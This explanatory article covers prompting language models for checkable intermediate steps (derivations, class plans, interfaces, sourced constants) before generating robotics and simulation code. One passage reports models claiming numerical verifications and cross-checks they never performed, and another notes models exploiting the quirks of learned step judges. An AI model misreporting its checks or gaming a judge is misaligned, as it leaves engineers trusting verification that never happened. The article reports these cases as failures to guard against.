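# Breaking AI code generation into steps that domain experts can check

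## What it means to ask for checkable steps before code

Engineers use large language models to write programs that simulate mechanisms, plan robot motion and control machines. A model can produce such a program in one go from a short description, and someone then has to decide whether to trust it. A mechanical engineer can usually judge an equation of motion but may not follow 800 lines of Python, while a programmer who follows the code may not notice that the equation in it is wrong.

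One remedy is to ask the model for intermediate artifacts before the final code. These are smaller pieces of work that a person or a tool can check separately, such as a derivation, a plan of the program's data types, or a small function with its tests. This mainly helps the domain expert, someone who knows the engineering problem well but may not be a skilled programmer.

### The basic procedure

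A robot arm with two links that moves in a flat plane makes a convenient example. Forward kinematics means computing where a robot's hand is from its joint angles. Inverse kinematics means computing the joint angles that put the hand at a wanted position, and there are often several answers (this arm can reach most points with its elbow bent either way). A program for the arm would come about in five steps:

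1. The engineer writes the problem statement: the link lengths L₁ and L₂, the units, the limits of each joint and what the program must compute.
2. The model writes the derivation. For the hand's position it should arrive at x = L₁ cos θ₁ + L₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂) and y = L₁ sin θ₁ + L₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂), where θ₂ is the angle of the second link relative to the first.
3. The model proposes a class structure, which is the plan of the program's data types, what each holds, what each can do and how they depend on one another.
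4. The model writes the helper functions, small functions that each do one job and that the main program calls, along with tests for them.
5. The model assembles the program from these parts.

After each step, a person or a tool checks the result, and the model revises it before the next step builds on it. Suppose the derivation for a two-link arm has θ₂ where it should have θ₁ + θ₂. The engineer can catch this error in the short formula by setting θ₁ to 90 degrees and θ₂ to zero. If both links are a metre long, the hand should be two metres directly above the base, but the faulty formula puts it one metre up and one metre to the side. The same error is harder to notice in a finished program, because it affects only a line or two among hundreds and the simulated arm still moves smoothly.

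The faulty formula would be correct if θ₂ were the angle from the horizontal. Much of what a reviewer has to settle is this kind of detail, which belongs in the function's interface, meaning its name, inputs and outputs, with their units, coordinate frames and shapes (the dimensions of its arrays). Interfaces easily go wrong. *ChatGPT for Robotics* (Vemprala, Bonatti and colleagues, 2023) presents, as an example of good prompting, a prompt that gave ChatGPT a list of functions for a household robot and asked for code to make an omelette. The function for moving to a location had an input named "object_name", but its description mentioned XYZ coordinates. The resulting program passed coordinates to it in some lines and the word "oil" in another. *cuRoboV2* (2026), on a software library for robot motion, describes a similar problem. Function signatures in the library's first version did not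 give the shape of the data, and coding assistants produced arrays of the wrong shape. The developers responded by documenting shape, data type and indexing on every public method.

A contract goes further than an interface by stating precisely what must be true before a function runs and what the function guarantees afterwards. For the arm's inverse kinematics, a contract might require the target to be within two metres of the base and guarantee that putting any returned pair of angles into the forward kinematics gives a position within a millimetre of the target.

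An integration error is a fault that arises when individually correct parts are combined, such as when one function returns degrees and the next takes radians. Traceability is a recorded link from each requirement or equation to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, so that an engineer who doubts a term in the derivation can find the lines that depend on it. *Large Language Model Assisted Human-AI Collaborative Development of Analytical Inverse Kinematics Solvers* (Su, 2026) uses a similar procedure for six-joint industrial robots.

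Single-prompt generation, by contrast, means asking for the whole program in one request. *G-Sim* (2025), a method for building simulators, comes close to this with a system prompt that instructs the model to write fully functional code, expect no human input at any stage and return the complete program. The prompts also describe submodules and how to couple them, so the result has parts, but no person approves those parts along the way.

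Modular prompting means asking a model for the parts of a program in separate, ordered requests, with or without a check between them. Many systems split the work only to improve the model's output. *ModuLoop* (2026) breaks an instruction for a robot into subtasks, turns each into a Python module and corrects the modules using runtime errors and performance measurements. This feedback comes from running the code, so an engineer who wanted to know whether the underlying geometry was right would still have to read the code. Vemprala and colleagues kept a person involved, but the user judged code the model had already written, by reading it or watching a simulation. They hoped this user might be non-technical, though a non-technical user could in practice rely only on the simulation.

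### Stepwise refinement and modules

Programmers worked out most of this procedure fifty years before language models could write code. *Program Development by Stepwise Refinement* (Wirth, 1978, first published in 1971) treats programming as a series of design decisions that break tasks into subtasks and data into data structures. The programmer starts with a statement of the whole task and replaces it with more detailed instructions, level by level, until every instruction is one the programming language provides. Each decision can be inspected before the next one depends on it.

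Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, addressed where to divide a program, which bears directly on how to prompt a model. He took a small program that lists every rotation of every line of a text in alphabetical order and divided it in two ways. The first division followed the order of processing: read the lines, rotate them, sort them, print them. The second gave each module a single design decision to hide from the rest, such as how the computer stores the lines. Both work, but changing how the program stores the lines would alter every module in the first division and only one in the second. Parnas concluded that it is almost always wrong to start from a flowchart when dividing a program into modules.

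Someone who asks a model for "the code for the first stage, then the second" is starting from a flowchart. In a robot program, Parnas's rule would instead put everything about how the program represents rotations into one module, regardless of which stages use it, so an expert could check the rotations without reading the rest. The five steps above follow this rule because they set the order in which people approve things, not the order in which the program runs.

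Parnas also expected modules to make a system easier to understand, because a reader could study it one module at a time. Checkable artifacts are meant to offer the same benefit. Parnas's comparison of the two designs on this point was a subjective judgment, and the paper reports no test with readers.

### Supervising the process or the outcome

The idea's other source is research on how to oversee AI systems. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from the research organisation Ought, contrasts two ways of building a machine-learning system. Ought defines a process-based system as one in which people break the task into pieces they understand and supervise the reasoning steps directly. In an outcome-based system, training adjusts the whole system at once and people supervise only the final result. The essay's engineering example is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work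 because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes unfold. The case for process-based systems rests on argument rather than experiment, and Ought concedes that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric.

Two experiments compared the approaches on mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used grade-school word problems to train one version of a language model only on whether its final answer was right, and another to imitate worked human solutions. The two gave wrong final answers at nearly the same rate, 23.5% and 22.3%. People who reviewed the solutions with correct final answers found a faulty step in 19.8% of those from the model trained on answers and 11.4% of those from the model trained on worked solutions. These estimates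 are noisy, and their ranges overlap. One solution stated that there are "2 days in a day" but still reached the right number of face masks.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder problems and models built on GPT-4. They trained reward models, which score another model's output, and used the scores to pick one solution out of many. One reward model was trained on final answers and the other on about 800,000 human labels of individual steps. The solutions picked by the step-trained model were correct on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, and it outperformed the answer-trained model at every number of candidate solutions. Because the two training sets differed in size and selection, the team repeated the comparison with small models trained on identical problems and solutions, using the large step-trained model in place of human labellers. Training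 on step labels again gave better results. The team attributes the near-tie in the earlier study to scale, since the two methods perform about equally when there are few step labels and many answer labels.

Both studies' measurements of what models can do are now out of date, and later work has been less enthusiastic about learned judges of steps. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained against such a judge can exploit its quirks without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with contracts that a program derives from type signatures and then checks.

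An engineer's approval of a derivation differs from a step label. The labels in these experiments trained a reward model that later ranked solutions, so they affected which solutions were likely to rank highest but did not certify any particular solution a user would receive. An engineer approves one derivation, which one program must then follow. That approval is useful even if the model learns nothing from it, provided the final code matches the derivation. Uesato and colleagues caution that written steps need not reflect a model's internal reasoning, but the approval is useful even if they don't. The labellers also had help that an engineer with a new mechanism lacks. Lightman's team gave them the correct final answer, and Uesato's team gave them a full reference solution.

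In code generation too, a correct result can rest on a wrong step, which someone who looks only at results will miss. Uesato and colleagues suggest giving feedback on outcomes where they can be evaluated reliably and completely, and on the process elsewhere. By that criterion, a robot controller that engineers can try in only a small sample of situations calls for feedback on the process.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

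People who recommend intermediate steps tend to make three claims at once: that the code gets better, that reviewers find more errors, and that the final code does what the approved artifacts specify. *Foundation Model Driven Robotics*, a 2025 review, is typical in saying that prompting a model to reason step by step both improves correctness and makes errors traceable. Either of these effects could occur without the other.

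A researcher can test whether splitting the task produces better code without using reviewers. The same model attempts the same problems with one prompt and with several, using similar amounts of compute, and the researcher runs tests on the resulting programs. The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems for which the model's first program passes the tests. A high pass@1 is not evidence that people find more errors. Testing that requires reviewers and programs with known faults. The researcher compares reviewers who saw the artifacts with reviewers who saw only the code, counting false alarms and time spent as well as errors found. In Uesato and colleagues' experiment, the rate of wrong answers barely changed while the rate of faulty steps fell by about two fifths, which is a reason not to infer one effect from another.

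The claim that the code matches the approved artifacts is separate from claims about the model's average performance or the reviewer's ability to spot errors. An engineer may approve the correct formula for the two-link arm, and the model may then write a function that leaves out θ₁. The arm would go to the wrong place even though the derivation was correct and the review was sound. Only comparing the code with the derivation would reveal the fault.

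### Who or what does the checking

The choice of artifact depends on who is going to check it.

| Checker | Artifacts it suits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Domain expert | Problem statement, derivation, expected behaviour in simple cases | Whether long code carries out the equations |
| Programmer | Class structure, interfaces, assembled program | Whether the physics is right |
| Test | Helper functions, assembled program | Inputs that nobody tried |
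| Symbolic algebra program | Derivation in closed form | Whether the starting assumptions fit the machine |
| Proof checker | Contract or proof in a formal language | Whether the formal statement is what the engineer meant |

Tests take the least effort of these to repeat and are the easiest to overrate. Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Structured programming* that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their ...". For the arm, the correct and faulty formulas agree for every value of θ₂ when θ₁ is zero, so the faulty one would pass a thousand tests with the first link held horizontal.

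An algebra program can check whether two formulas agree at every angle, not just at sampled ones, by subtracting one from the other and trying to simplify the difference to zero. Such tools handled robot kinematics well before language models did. *IKBT* (2017) takes a table of parameters that describe an arm's joints, derives the forward equations symbolically and looks for closed-form inverse solutions. If the engineer enters the wrong parameters, the algebra will still be correct, but the results will describe a different robot.

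A proof checker requires more from the model, which has to write every step in a form that a machine can verify. The sample proof in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) has four lines, each either an assumption or a step with its justification. Few engineers write their derivations that way, so someone also has to confirm that the formal version matches the original.

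Numerical solvers can check a physical model that has no simple formula. In *MARC* (2026), a language model describes a mechanism, such as a four-cylinder crank and its pistons, as an executable graph of rigid parts and connections. Numerical tools then solve for the motion as the crank turns and measure any violation of the constraints, and the model uses the results to correct its program. The solver can detect that a connecting rod has come off its pin without anyone reading the code. The engineer is responsible for whether the pistons have the stroke the engine needs, and must include that figure in the problem statement.

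## Derivations and physical models written out before the code

A domain expert can review a derivation in minutes if it leaves nothing to guess. Engineers who write for one another often skip details such as which way an axis points, so whoever writes the prompt has to ask for them. Six items cover most problems in mechanics: the assumptions, the coordinate frames, the symbols with their units, the equations, the number of solutions to expect, and the source of every constant. The answer fits in a table for the two-link arm from the previous section, now with both links 1 m long and with a and b in place of θ₁ and θ₂.

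| Item | Two-link arm |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | Rigid links, no play in the joints, motion in one plane, no joint limits |
| Coordinate frame | Origin at the first joint, x to the right, y up, angles positive anticlockwise |
| Symbols and units | L₁, L₂: link lengths (m). x, y: hand position (m). a: angle of the first link from the x-axis (rad). b: angle of the second link from the line of the first (rad) |
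| Equations | x = L₁ cos a + L₂ cos(a + b), y = L₁ sin a + L₂ sin(a + b) |
| Solutions of the inverse problem | Two for most points within reach, one at full stretch, none beyond |
| Source of constants | L₁ = L₂ = 1 m, chosen for the example. For a real arm, a drawing or a measurement |

For a simulation of heat flow, the written model also needs to include the conditions at the edges of the region and the starting temperatures. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models write a "physics contract" before producing input files for MOOSE, a program that solves such problems numerically. The contract lists the terms of the governing equations, the boundary and initial conditions, the coefficients, the region to simulate and the method of stepping through time. They wanted this list because a simulation can run without errors even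 when its equations are missing a term. When they repaired generated files using only the program's error messages, about 40% of their 220 test cases ran but still solved the wrong physics.

Scripts for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms, depend on units, geometry, boundary conditions and material parameters. In *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026), experts scored such scripts by hand against a checklist of parameters for each prompt. The method was reliable, but it does not scale well and is not easy to apply to new types of simulation.

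### Deriving the arm's equations

The elbow sits at the end of the first link, at (cos a, sin a). The second link makes an angle of a + b with the x-axis, so the hand is a further cos(a + b) across and sin(a + b) up:

x = cos a + cos(a + b)

y = sin a + sin(a + b)

For the inverse problem, squaring both equations and adding them removes a, because cos a cos(a + b) + sin a sin(a + b) is just cos b:

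x² + y² = 2 + 2 cos b

cos b = (x² + y² − 2) / 2

An angle and its negative have the same cosine, so this gives two values of b, one for each way the elbow can bend.

To find a, consider the straight line from the base to the hand. Its angle from the x-axis is atan2(y, x), where atan2 is a version of the inverse tangent that uses the signs of both coordinates to pick the right quadrant. Because the links are equally long, this line points exactly halfway between the directions of the two links, at an angle of a + b/2. Therefore:

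a = atan2(y, x) − b/2

For the target (1, 1), x² + y² = 2, so cos b = 0 and b is either 90° or −90°. The line to the hand is at 45°, so the two solutions for (a, b) are (0°, 90°), where the arm goes across and then up, and (90°, −90°), where it goes up and then across. Arms with more joints lead to harder trigonometric equations, which engineers usually leave to a tested solver.

### Four checks on the derivation

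An expert can find most mistakes in the algebra without repeating it. *Sensemaking of physics equations* (Hofmann, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes six strategies that physicists use to make sense of an equation, including dimensional analysis, special cases and limiting cases. The 31 physicists surveyed, all at one university, called the strategies indispensable and judged limiting cases harder for students than dimensional analysis. For the arm, checking limiting cases catches the more dangerous mistake.

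Every term in an equation must have the same unit, and a cosine must equal a pure number. With the link lengths written as symbols, the formula for the elbow angle b is cos b = (x² + y² − L₁² − L₂²) / (2 L₁L₂). If the model leaves L₂ out of the denominator, the right-hand side becomes a length, and a reviewer can reject it without knowing anything else about the arm. If the model had replaced both lengths with 1, the faulty formula would look identical to the correct one. It would also pass every test on an arm with one-metre links, then fail on an arm with different link lengths. The prompt should therefore ask the model to keep constants as symbols until the last step.

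Software can take over part of this work. In *Decidable By Construction* (2026), a programmer declares units in the code, and the compiler rejects code that subtracts mass times velocity from a force. This helps only if the declared units are right. *AI Buckingham* (2026) describes a system that looks for scaling laws in data and also checks the units assigned to each quantity. A language model assigns the units, and a program compares them with reference records that the model cites. By default, the system allows up to two revisions.

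A unit check cannot catch a wrong sign or a missing factor of two. It also cannot catch the error from the previous section, where the model wrote b in place of a + b, because both expressions are angles.

When b = 0, the arm is straight, so the hand should be two metres from the base for every value of a. The equations pass this test because they become x = 2 cos a and y = 2 sin a. The faulty version gives x = cos a + 1 and y = sin a, which puts the hand two metres away only when a is zero. A similar test is to set b = 180°, which folds the arm completely and should bring the hand back to the base.

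**The number of solutions.** A model that takes the inverse cosine but omits the negative value will return only one answer for (1, 1). That answer is correct, so it will pass a test that only checks whether the hand arrives. But the arm will fail to reach some targets that it could reach with its elbow bent the other way, for example when an obstacle blocks one pose. The number of solutions also depends on the stated assumptions. If the elbow can bend only from 0° to 150°, (90°, −90°) is no longer available. At the base, there are infinitely many solutions because a folded arm can point in any direction, so the code needs a rule for that case.

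**Substitution back.** Putting (0°, 90°) into the forward equations gives x = 1 + 0 and y = 0 + 1, and putting in (90°, −90°) gives x = 0 + 1 and y = 1 + 0. Both pairs put the hand at the target, (1, 1). This check catches a model that has found the right angles but paired them wrongly, such as (0°, −90°), which puts the hand at (1, −1).

Substitution tests the inverse only against the forward equations, so it can miss an error in those equations. If they mistakenly use b in place of a + b, the inverse problem for (1, 1) has the expected two solutions, (0°, 90°) and (90°, 0°), and both satisfy the faulty equations exactly. On the real arm, (90°, 0°) would put the hand at (0, 2), well over a metre from the target. Of the four checks, only the straight-arm limit catches this error.

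The engineer should run these checks or do them by hand, because a model's written claim that "substituting back confirms the result" looks the same whether or not the model did the substitution. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) documents models that described calculations they had never carried out. QwQ-32B supported its answer about the accuracy of a numerical scheme with a "numerical verification" that it had not run, and ClimateGPT-70B made up a cross-check.

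### Faults that only the steps reveal

An expert could redo the arm's short derivation from scratch, but intermediate results matter more in longer derivations. In *INGRID*, Jia, Zhang and Chirikjian (2025) used language models to design parallel robots, in which several chains of joints connect a base to one moving platform. They divided the work into four tasks, in which the model works out which constraints give the platform the motion the user wants, generates joints that respect those constraints, arranges the joints into chains, and explains the chains so that the user can build a mechanism from them. They uploaded five text files of concepts, symbols and rules to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1.

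The second task relies on screw theory, which describes a small motion with six numbers, three for rotation and three for translation. Rotation about the x-axis is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Sliding along y is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0), and sliding along z is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1). Adding sliding along y and z to the rotation gives (1, 0, 0, 0, p, q), which is still a pure rotation, but about an axis parallel to x and shifted to one side. A chain that has to rotate about x and slide along y and z can therefore consist of three hinges with parallel axes. It needs three because it has three independent motions, and a fourth hinge would add no new motion.

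The models got this step wrong in two systematic ways. Sometimes they combined the rotation with sliding along y but not with sliding along z. At other times they combined the motions one pair at a time and produced four hinges instead of the correct three. Jia and colleagues replaced the open instruction with a decision tree. If both sliding motions are available, the model combines the rotation with both at once and produces three hinges. If only one is available, it produces two. The same rule applies to rotations about y and z.

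The omissions would have been hard to find in the finished designs. For one type of robot, the system listed 28 possible chains, and a reader can't tell from that list whether a 29th is missing. The team simulated three of the resulting mechanisms and confirmed that they moved as intended, which shows that those designs were valid but not that the list was complete. The list of combinations, however, is short enough to count.

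Jia and colleagues describe the faults but don't report how often they occurred before and after the change, so their account is the only evidence that the decision tree helped. They also built the system for people with no training in mechanism design, who could not have spotted either fault. Specialists inspected the steps during development and turned what they found into a rule, so later users benefit without inspecting the steps themselves.

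### Translating a physical model into formal logic

A derivation in ordinary notation leaves some assumptions unstated even when an expert has approved it, while a formal language requires them to be written out. *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could translate word problems about motion into differential game logic, a language for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden changes. A theorem prover can work with formulas in this logic.

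The model receives the problem in plain English, a list of common syntax mistakes and up to four solved examples. It proposes a formula, which goes to the parser of the KeYmaera X prover. If the parser rejects the formula, the system turns the error into a short hint and the model tries again, up to three times. If the formula parses, a program checks its meaning by working out symbolically the conditions under which it holds and testing whether they match the problem's known solution. The program also counts how many variables the formula changes, because a model could otherwise pass by stating the answer without describing any motion.

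The team gave each model five attempts at each of 20 hard undergraduate physics problems. With solved examples in the prompt, OpenAI's o3 produced at least one acceptable formula for 70% of the problems, GPT-4.1 for 45% and GPT-4o for 20%. Without examples, GPT-4o failed on all 20. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The scoring was also lenient, since one acceptable attempt in five was enough. An engineer with a new mechanism has no known solution to test against, so they could not tell which of the five attempts to keep.

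The paper's worked example shows an error that the check of meaning can find. In the problem, a point covers half of a distance at speed v₀, then covers the rest at v₁ for half of the remaining time and at v₂ for the other half. The textbook gives its mean speed as 2v₀(v₁ + v₂) / (2v₀ + v₁ + v₂). One formal version of the problem set the half-distance to whatever the point covered in the first phase, instead of testing that the point had covered the required amount. The point could then stand still throughout, and any mean speed would satisfy the formula.

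The corrected formula still did not match the textbook's answer, which holds only if the distance is not zero and v₀ and v₁ + v₂ are both positive. The book does not state these assumptions. Few engineers would object to them, but a program that receives a distance of zero has to handle that case.

Other errors come from small differences in wording. A displacement can be negative but a distance cannot, and replacing "at most" with "less than" can leave a formal model with no possible motion. On the hardest problems, though, the main obstacle was the checker. No AI model solved six of the problems, and in each case the best attempt may have been correct but was too complicated for the checker to confirm. Two of the six asked for an optimum, such as the launch angle that minimises a boat's drift. Two had equations of motion that the checker could not handle, including one about drones that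 chase each other in a shrinking triangle. The other two had several phases or continuously changing acceleration. Mechanisms with many joints and varying forces are difficult in similar ways, so an engineer who asks for a formal model of one may get a model that nobody can check.

### How well models set up mechanical systems

Many engineers never write the equations of motion. They describe the bodies, joints, springs and loads to a simulation program, which assembles the equations. Experts then need to check this description of the physical model. Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models write such descriptions correctly for Exudyn, a program for simulating connected bodies, in *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*.

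The benchmark has 84 tasks on three levels. Level 1 has 30 simple systems of point masses, single rigid bodies, springs and distance constraints, such as a pendulum. Level 2 has 20 systems with joints, rolling or contact, such as a Newton's cradle or a simple car. Level 3 has 34 tasks with flexible parts, in which the model first creates the exact shape of a part and prepares it for a calculation of how it bends, then assembles the parts into a machine. Each task is a text template into which the benchmark inserts random values, typically for five to ten parameters such as mass and length. The model picks the simulation components it needs from a list, receives documentation for them and writes the Python code.

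For every task, an expert wrote a reference simulation that accepts the same random values. The benchmark runs both programs with identical solver settings and compares the positions of all bodies over time, allowing only a tiny numerical difference. It also turns each simulation into a graph, with the bodies, joints and loads as nodes and their connections as edges. One test checks whether the two graphs have the same structure, and another checks whether the masses, stiffnesses and other values attached to the nodes agree. Flexible parts must also match the expert's in mass, shape and natural frequencies.

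The table shows results for the two proprietary models and four open-weight models. The open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, ran without extended reasoning. The middle column is the study's estimate of errors in the mechanics, calculated as the share of rigid-body runs that completed the simulation minus the share that passed every comparison.

| Model | Rigid-body tasks passed | Ran but failed a comparison | Flexible-body tasks passed |
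|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.4% | 8.3% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.0% | 12.9% | 59.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 82.1% | 11.9% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.1% | 14.8% | 52.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 81.1% | 14.9% | 32.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 66.0% | 18.7% | 5.0% |

The 32 open-weight models averaged 37.1% on rigid-body tasks. Newer models generally did better, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger ones, so these scores will soon be out of date. The pattern of errors is more informative. Among the eight best open-weight models, 9.9% of runs never completed a simulation, which an engineer would notice. Another 17.1% ran to the end but failed a comparison.

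Some of those failures may be harmless, because the comparison is strict. An engineer can correctly model a shock absorber as one component or as a separate spring and damper, but the two models have different graphs. In at least 4.7% of Claude Opus 4.8's runs, the motion matched the expert's but something else did not. Such a mismatch can still matter later. If a body never rotates in a test, it will move correctly even with the wrong moment of inertia, and the error will appear only when someone changes the load. A reviewer who reads the list of masses and inertias can find the error earlier.

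A flexible table shows how such errors arise. The part's origin is at the tabletop's centre of mass. To stand the table on the floor, the model has to raise the origin by the height of the feet plus half the thickness of the top, but many models used only the height of the feet. A written statement of the coordinate frame would put "origin at the centre of the top" next to "height = height of the feet", where the conflict is easy to see.

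The study did not ask models to write out such statements, so its results don't show whether doing so would have prevented the errors. With extended reasoning switched on, five open-weight models averaged 13 errors in positions and kinematics, down from 42, and 10 errors in mass and inertia, down from 41. These counts cover only runs that had passed the earlier comparisons. Overall success rose by five to nine percentage points for three of the models, with Gemma 4 31B reaching 86.0%, and fell by about four points for the two Qwen models. Working through a problem before coding seems to help with geometry, but not reliably enough to replace a check.

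Gerstmayr and colleagues also examined by hand the tasks that the best models failed. They report that the strongest model uncovered about as many human errors in the task descriptions and reference simulations as it made itself on the rigid-body tasks. An engineer who disagrees with the model's derivation should therefore recheck the problem statement before assuming the model is wrong.

### Where the constants come from

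None of the four checks on the arm tests the input numbers. If the second link is really 0.99 m long and the model used 1 m, the units still agree, the straight arm has the length that the formula predicts, there are two solutions, and both substitute back exactly. But in the pose (0°, 90°), the real hand is a centimetre too low.

A recent model made this kind of mistake on a well-known robot. *BiGym 2.0* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents write programs that control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot in household tasks. In the main comparison, the agents received camera images and joint readings but no geometric model of the arms, and they could not open the simulator's files. Claude Opus 5.5 supplied the geometry from memory. In 22 of its 27 programs, the distances between the arm joints match the first version of the manufacturer's public robot description to five significant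 figures.

The simulator used a later version of the manufacturer's description, in which two of the seven offsets differ from the original release. The model placed the shoulder joint 0.23778 m above the torso's reference point instead of 0.24778 m, and it wrote 0.046 m instead of 0.051 m for an offset at the wrist. Both wrong values appear in the original release, which makes them more convincing than a guess.

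The task results did not reveal the error. One program that used the recalled geometry had to touch a red sphere with either hand, and it succeeded in all 100 test runs. Together, the two wrong offsets shift the calculated hand position by at most 1.5 cm, and the task accepts anything within 5 cm of the target. The program also corrected small errors by sweeping the hand through the estimated position and checking whether the sphere lit up. There is no evidence that the wrong offsets caused the failures in other tasks, and GPT-6 Astra, which used no recalled geometry, had a similar average score. The offsets would be more likely to cause failures in a task with a tolerance of a few millimetres.

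In the published excerpt of that program, the offsets appear as bare numbers inside the function that calculates the hand's position. A reviewer could confirm every rotation and sum and still approve a model of the wrong arm. In one session, the model's closing message included the statement that "the arm model uses G1 link lengths from memory of the robot description". That sentence is more useful to a reviewer than the extra digits because it identifies which numbers to look up. Zhang and colleagues add that agents may do worse on robots whose published geometry they have not memorised.

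Automatic comparison of equations has a similar limitation. Song and colleagues score generated simulations mainly on structure, and their score does not cover the size of coefficients hidden in long chains of material definitions. The score could therefore miss an error in a simulation of a steel plate that has every term in place but uses the conductivity of aluminium.

Each constant should be listed with its source document, the document's version, and whether the value is nominal or measured. Nominal values can be inaccurate for a particular robot even when they come from the correct file. *Real-Time Conformal-Seeded Hybrid Inverse Kinematics for Offset Redundant Manipulators* (2026) warns that manufacturing tolerances and assembly errors can make a robot's true geometry differ from its nominal parameters, which makes calculations based on those parameters less accurate.

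The intended use of a constant matters too. *Reproducible Dynamic Parameter Identification for a Low-Cost Robot Arm* (2026) gives a table of parameters for the CRANE-X7 arm and explains why it leaves out two offsets from the manufacturer's file. One is a rise of 0.105 m along the axis of the first joint, which is vertical, so the rise does not affect the forces that the study calculates. If someone copied the table into a program for positioning the hand, the program would calculate the arm's position as lower than it is and place the hand more than ten centimetres too high. The note about the omission would prevent this error.

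Engineers can also stop the language model from supplying constants. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) describes an assistant for semiconductor production in which every numerical result comes from a call to a validated model, with a record of the inputs and outputs. Similarly, a robot program can read link lengths from the robot's description file, so the reviewer only has to confirm that the file belongs to the robot on the bench.

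## Class structures, interfaces and diagrams as a plan for the code

A derivation lists the link lengths and their source, but it doesn't show where the program will store them or which parts of the program can change them. The class structure specifies both, so an expert can read it to see which quantities the program stores, which it computes when needed, what can change each one, and where one physical assumption depends on another.

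### A class structure for the arm

For the two-link arm, a model's plan might include four classes. Link and Joint describe the parts, Robot combines them, and Solver solves the inverse problem.

| Class | Stores | Computes | What may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | Length (m) | Nothing | Nothing, once the program has read the robot's description file |
| Joint | Current angle (rad), lower and upper limits (rad) | Whether an angle is within the limits | The angle, and only through `set_angle` |
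| Robot | Two links and two joints, in order from the base | Hand position | Nothing directly |
| Solver | Which robot it works on | Every pair of angles that reaches a target | Nothing |

The interfaces use the same angles a and b as the derivation.

| Function | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| `Joint.allows` | One angle (rad) | True or false |
| `Joint.set_angle` | One angle (rad) | Nothing, or an error if the angle is outside the limits |
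| `Robot.hand_position` | One pair (a, b) (rad) | One pair (x, y) (m), measured from the base |
| `Solver.solve` | One pair (x, y) (m), measured from the base | A list of zero, one or two pairs (a, b) (rad), all within the limits, or an error if the target is the base itself |

The Robot class computes the hand's position from the joint angles instead of storing it. If it also stored the position, the program would have two records of where the arm is, and they would disagree whenever a joint moved and the stored position wasn't updated.

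Because `hand_position` takes angles as an input instead of reading them from the joints, Solver can test a possible solution without changing the joints. Otherwise, Solver would have to write each trial pair of angles into the joints, and a controller running at the same time could move the real arm to a pose that Solver was only testing.

The class structure, unlike the equations, assumes that the elbow's range is the same in every pose, because each joint checks its own limits without using the other joint's angle. On some arms, the motor for the second link sits at the base and drives the link through a rod, so how far the elbow can bend depends on the shoulder's angle. The formula for the hand's position is the same for both designs, so reviewing the derivation would not reveal the assumption. A mechanical engineer who sees separate limits in each joint may well ask whether the elbow's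 range depends on the shoulder.

### Two faults in the interfaces

Suppose the manufacturer's data sheet gives the elbow's range as 0° to 150°, and the model puts those numbers into Joint as degrees while Solver works in radians. An elbow angle in radians never exceeds π (about 3.14), so the upper limit of 150 will never exclude an angle. The lower limit still works, because zero is the same in both units.

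The program would give correct answers for every target more than about 52 cm from the base, because the elbow doesn't have to bend past 150° to reach them. A test with the target (1, 1) would therefore pass. For closer targets, the program would return poses that the real elbow can't reach. A reviewer could spot the fault in the interfaces without doing any algebra, because one line would have "deg" where the others have "rad". The fault wouldn't be visible in an interface that gave the type only as "number".

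The other fault is that the `solve` function returns a single pair of angles, so it can't return a second solution or report that there is none. For a target out of reach, the model has to write code that returns something else, such as the angles for the nearest point the arm can reach. Changing the output to a list takes one line at this stage, but once other code depends on the function, every part that expects a single pair has to change too.

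A correct interface doesn't guarantee correct code. A function that promises radians can still return degrees, and finding that out requires running it.

### Choosing boundaries that an expert recognises

Classes for links and joints are easy to review because mechanical engineers already think in those terms. A model could write code that behaves the same way using classes called ArmManager, MathUtils and StateHandler, but an engineer who wanted to check the elbow's limits would not know which one to open.

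In *What You See Is What It Does*, Meng and Jackson (2025) call software illegible when its code doesn't correspond directly to the behaviour people observe. They propose building programs from "concepts", which are fully independent modules, and "synchronizations", which are explicit rules for how an action in one concept triggers an action in another. MIT EECS's *MIT researchers propose a new model for legible, modular software* gives the example of the code for a social network's share button, which is usually scattered across the services for posting, notification and authentication. Meng hopes that concepts will "map to familiar phenomena".

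In a robot program, one such rule might be that when the gripper closes on a part, the program adds the part's mass to the load on the last link. An engineer can check that sentence, but if the update appears only in the gripper's code, the engineer may never learn that closing the gripper changes the load. The proposal's case study covered liking, commenting and sharing, so applying the proposal to machines is an extrapolation. Tools can also check explicit rules. *Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design* (2026) pairs a model that proposes designs with a verifier that returns counterexamples.

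Models that choose module boundaries themselves may choose badly or ignore existing ones. Kravchuk-Kirilyuk, Graciolli and Amin (2025), in *The Modular Imperative*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 to build a mock blog dashboard. Without guidance on structure, it put everything into a single 586-line file. With a written specification of the modules, it produced separate files, but they had hidden dependencies and duplicate data that someone would have to keep consistent by hand. The code was also four times as long and had no extra features.

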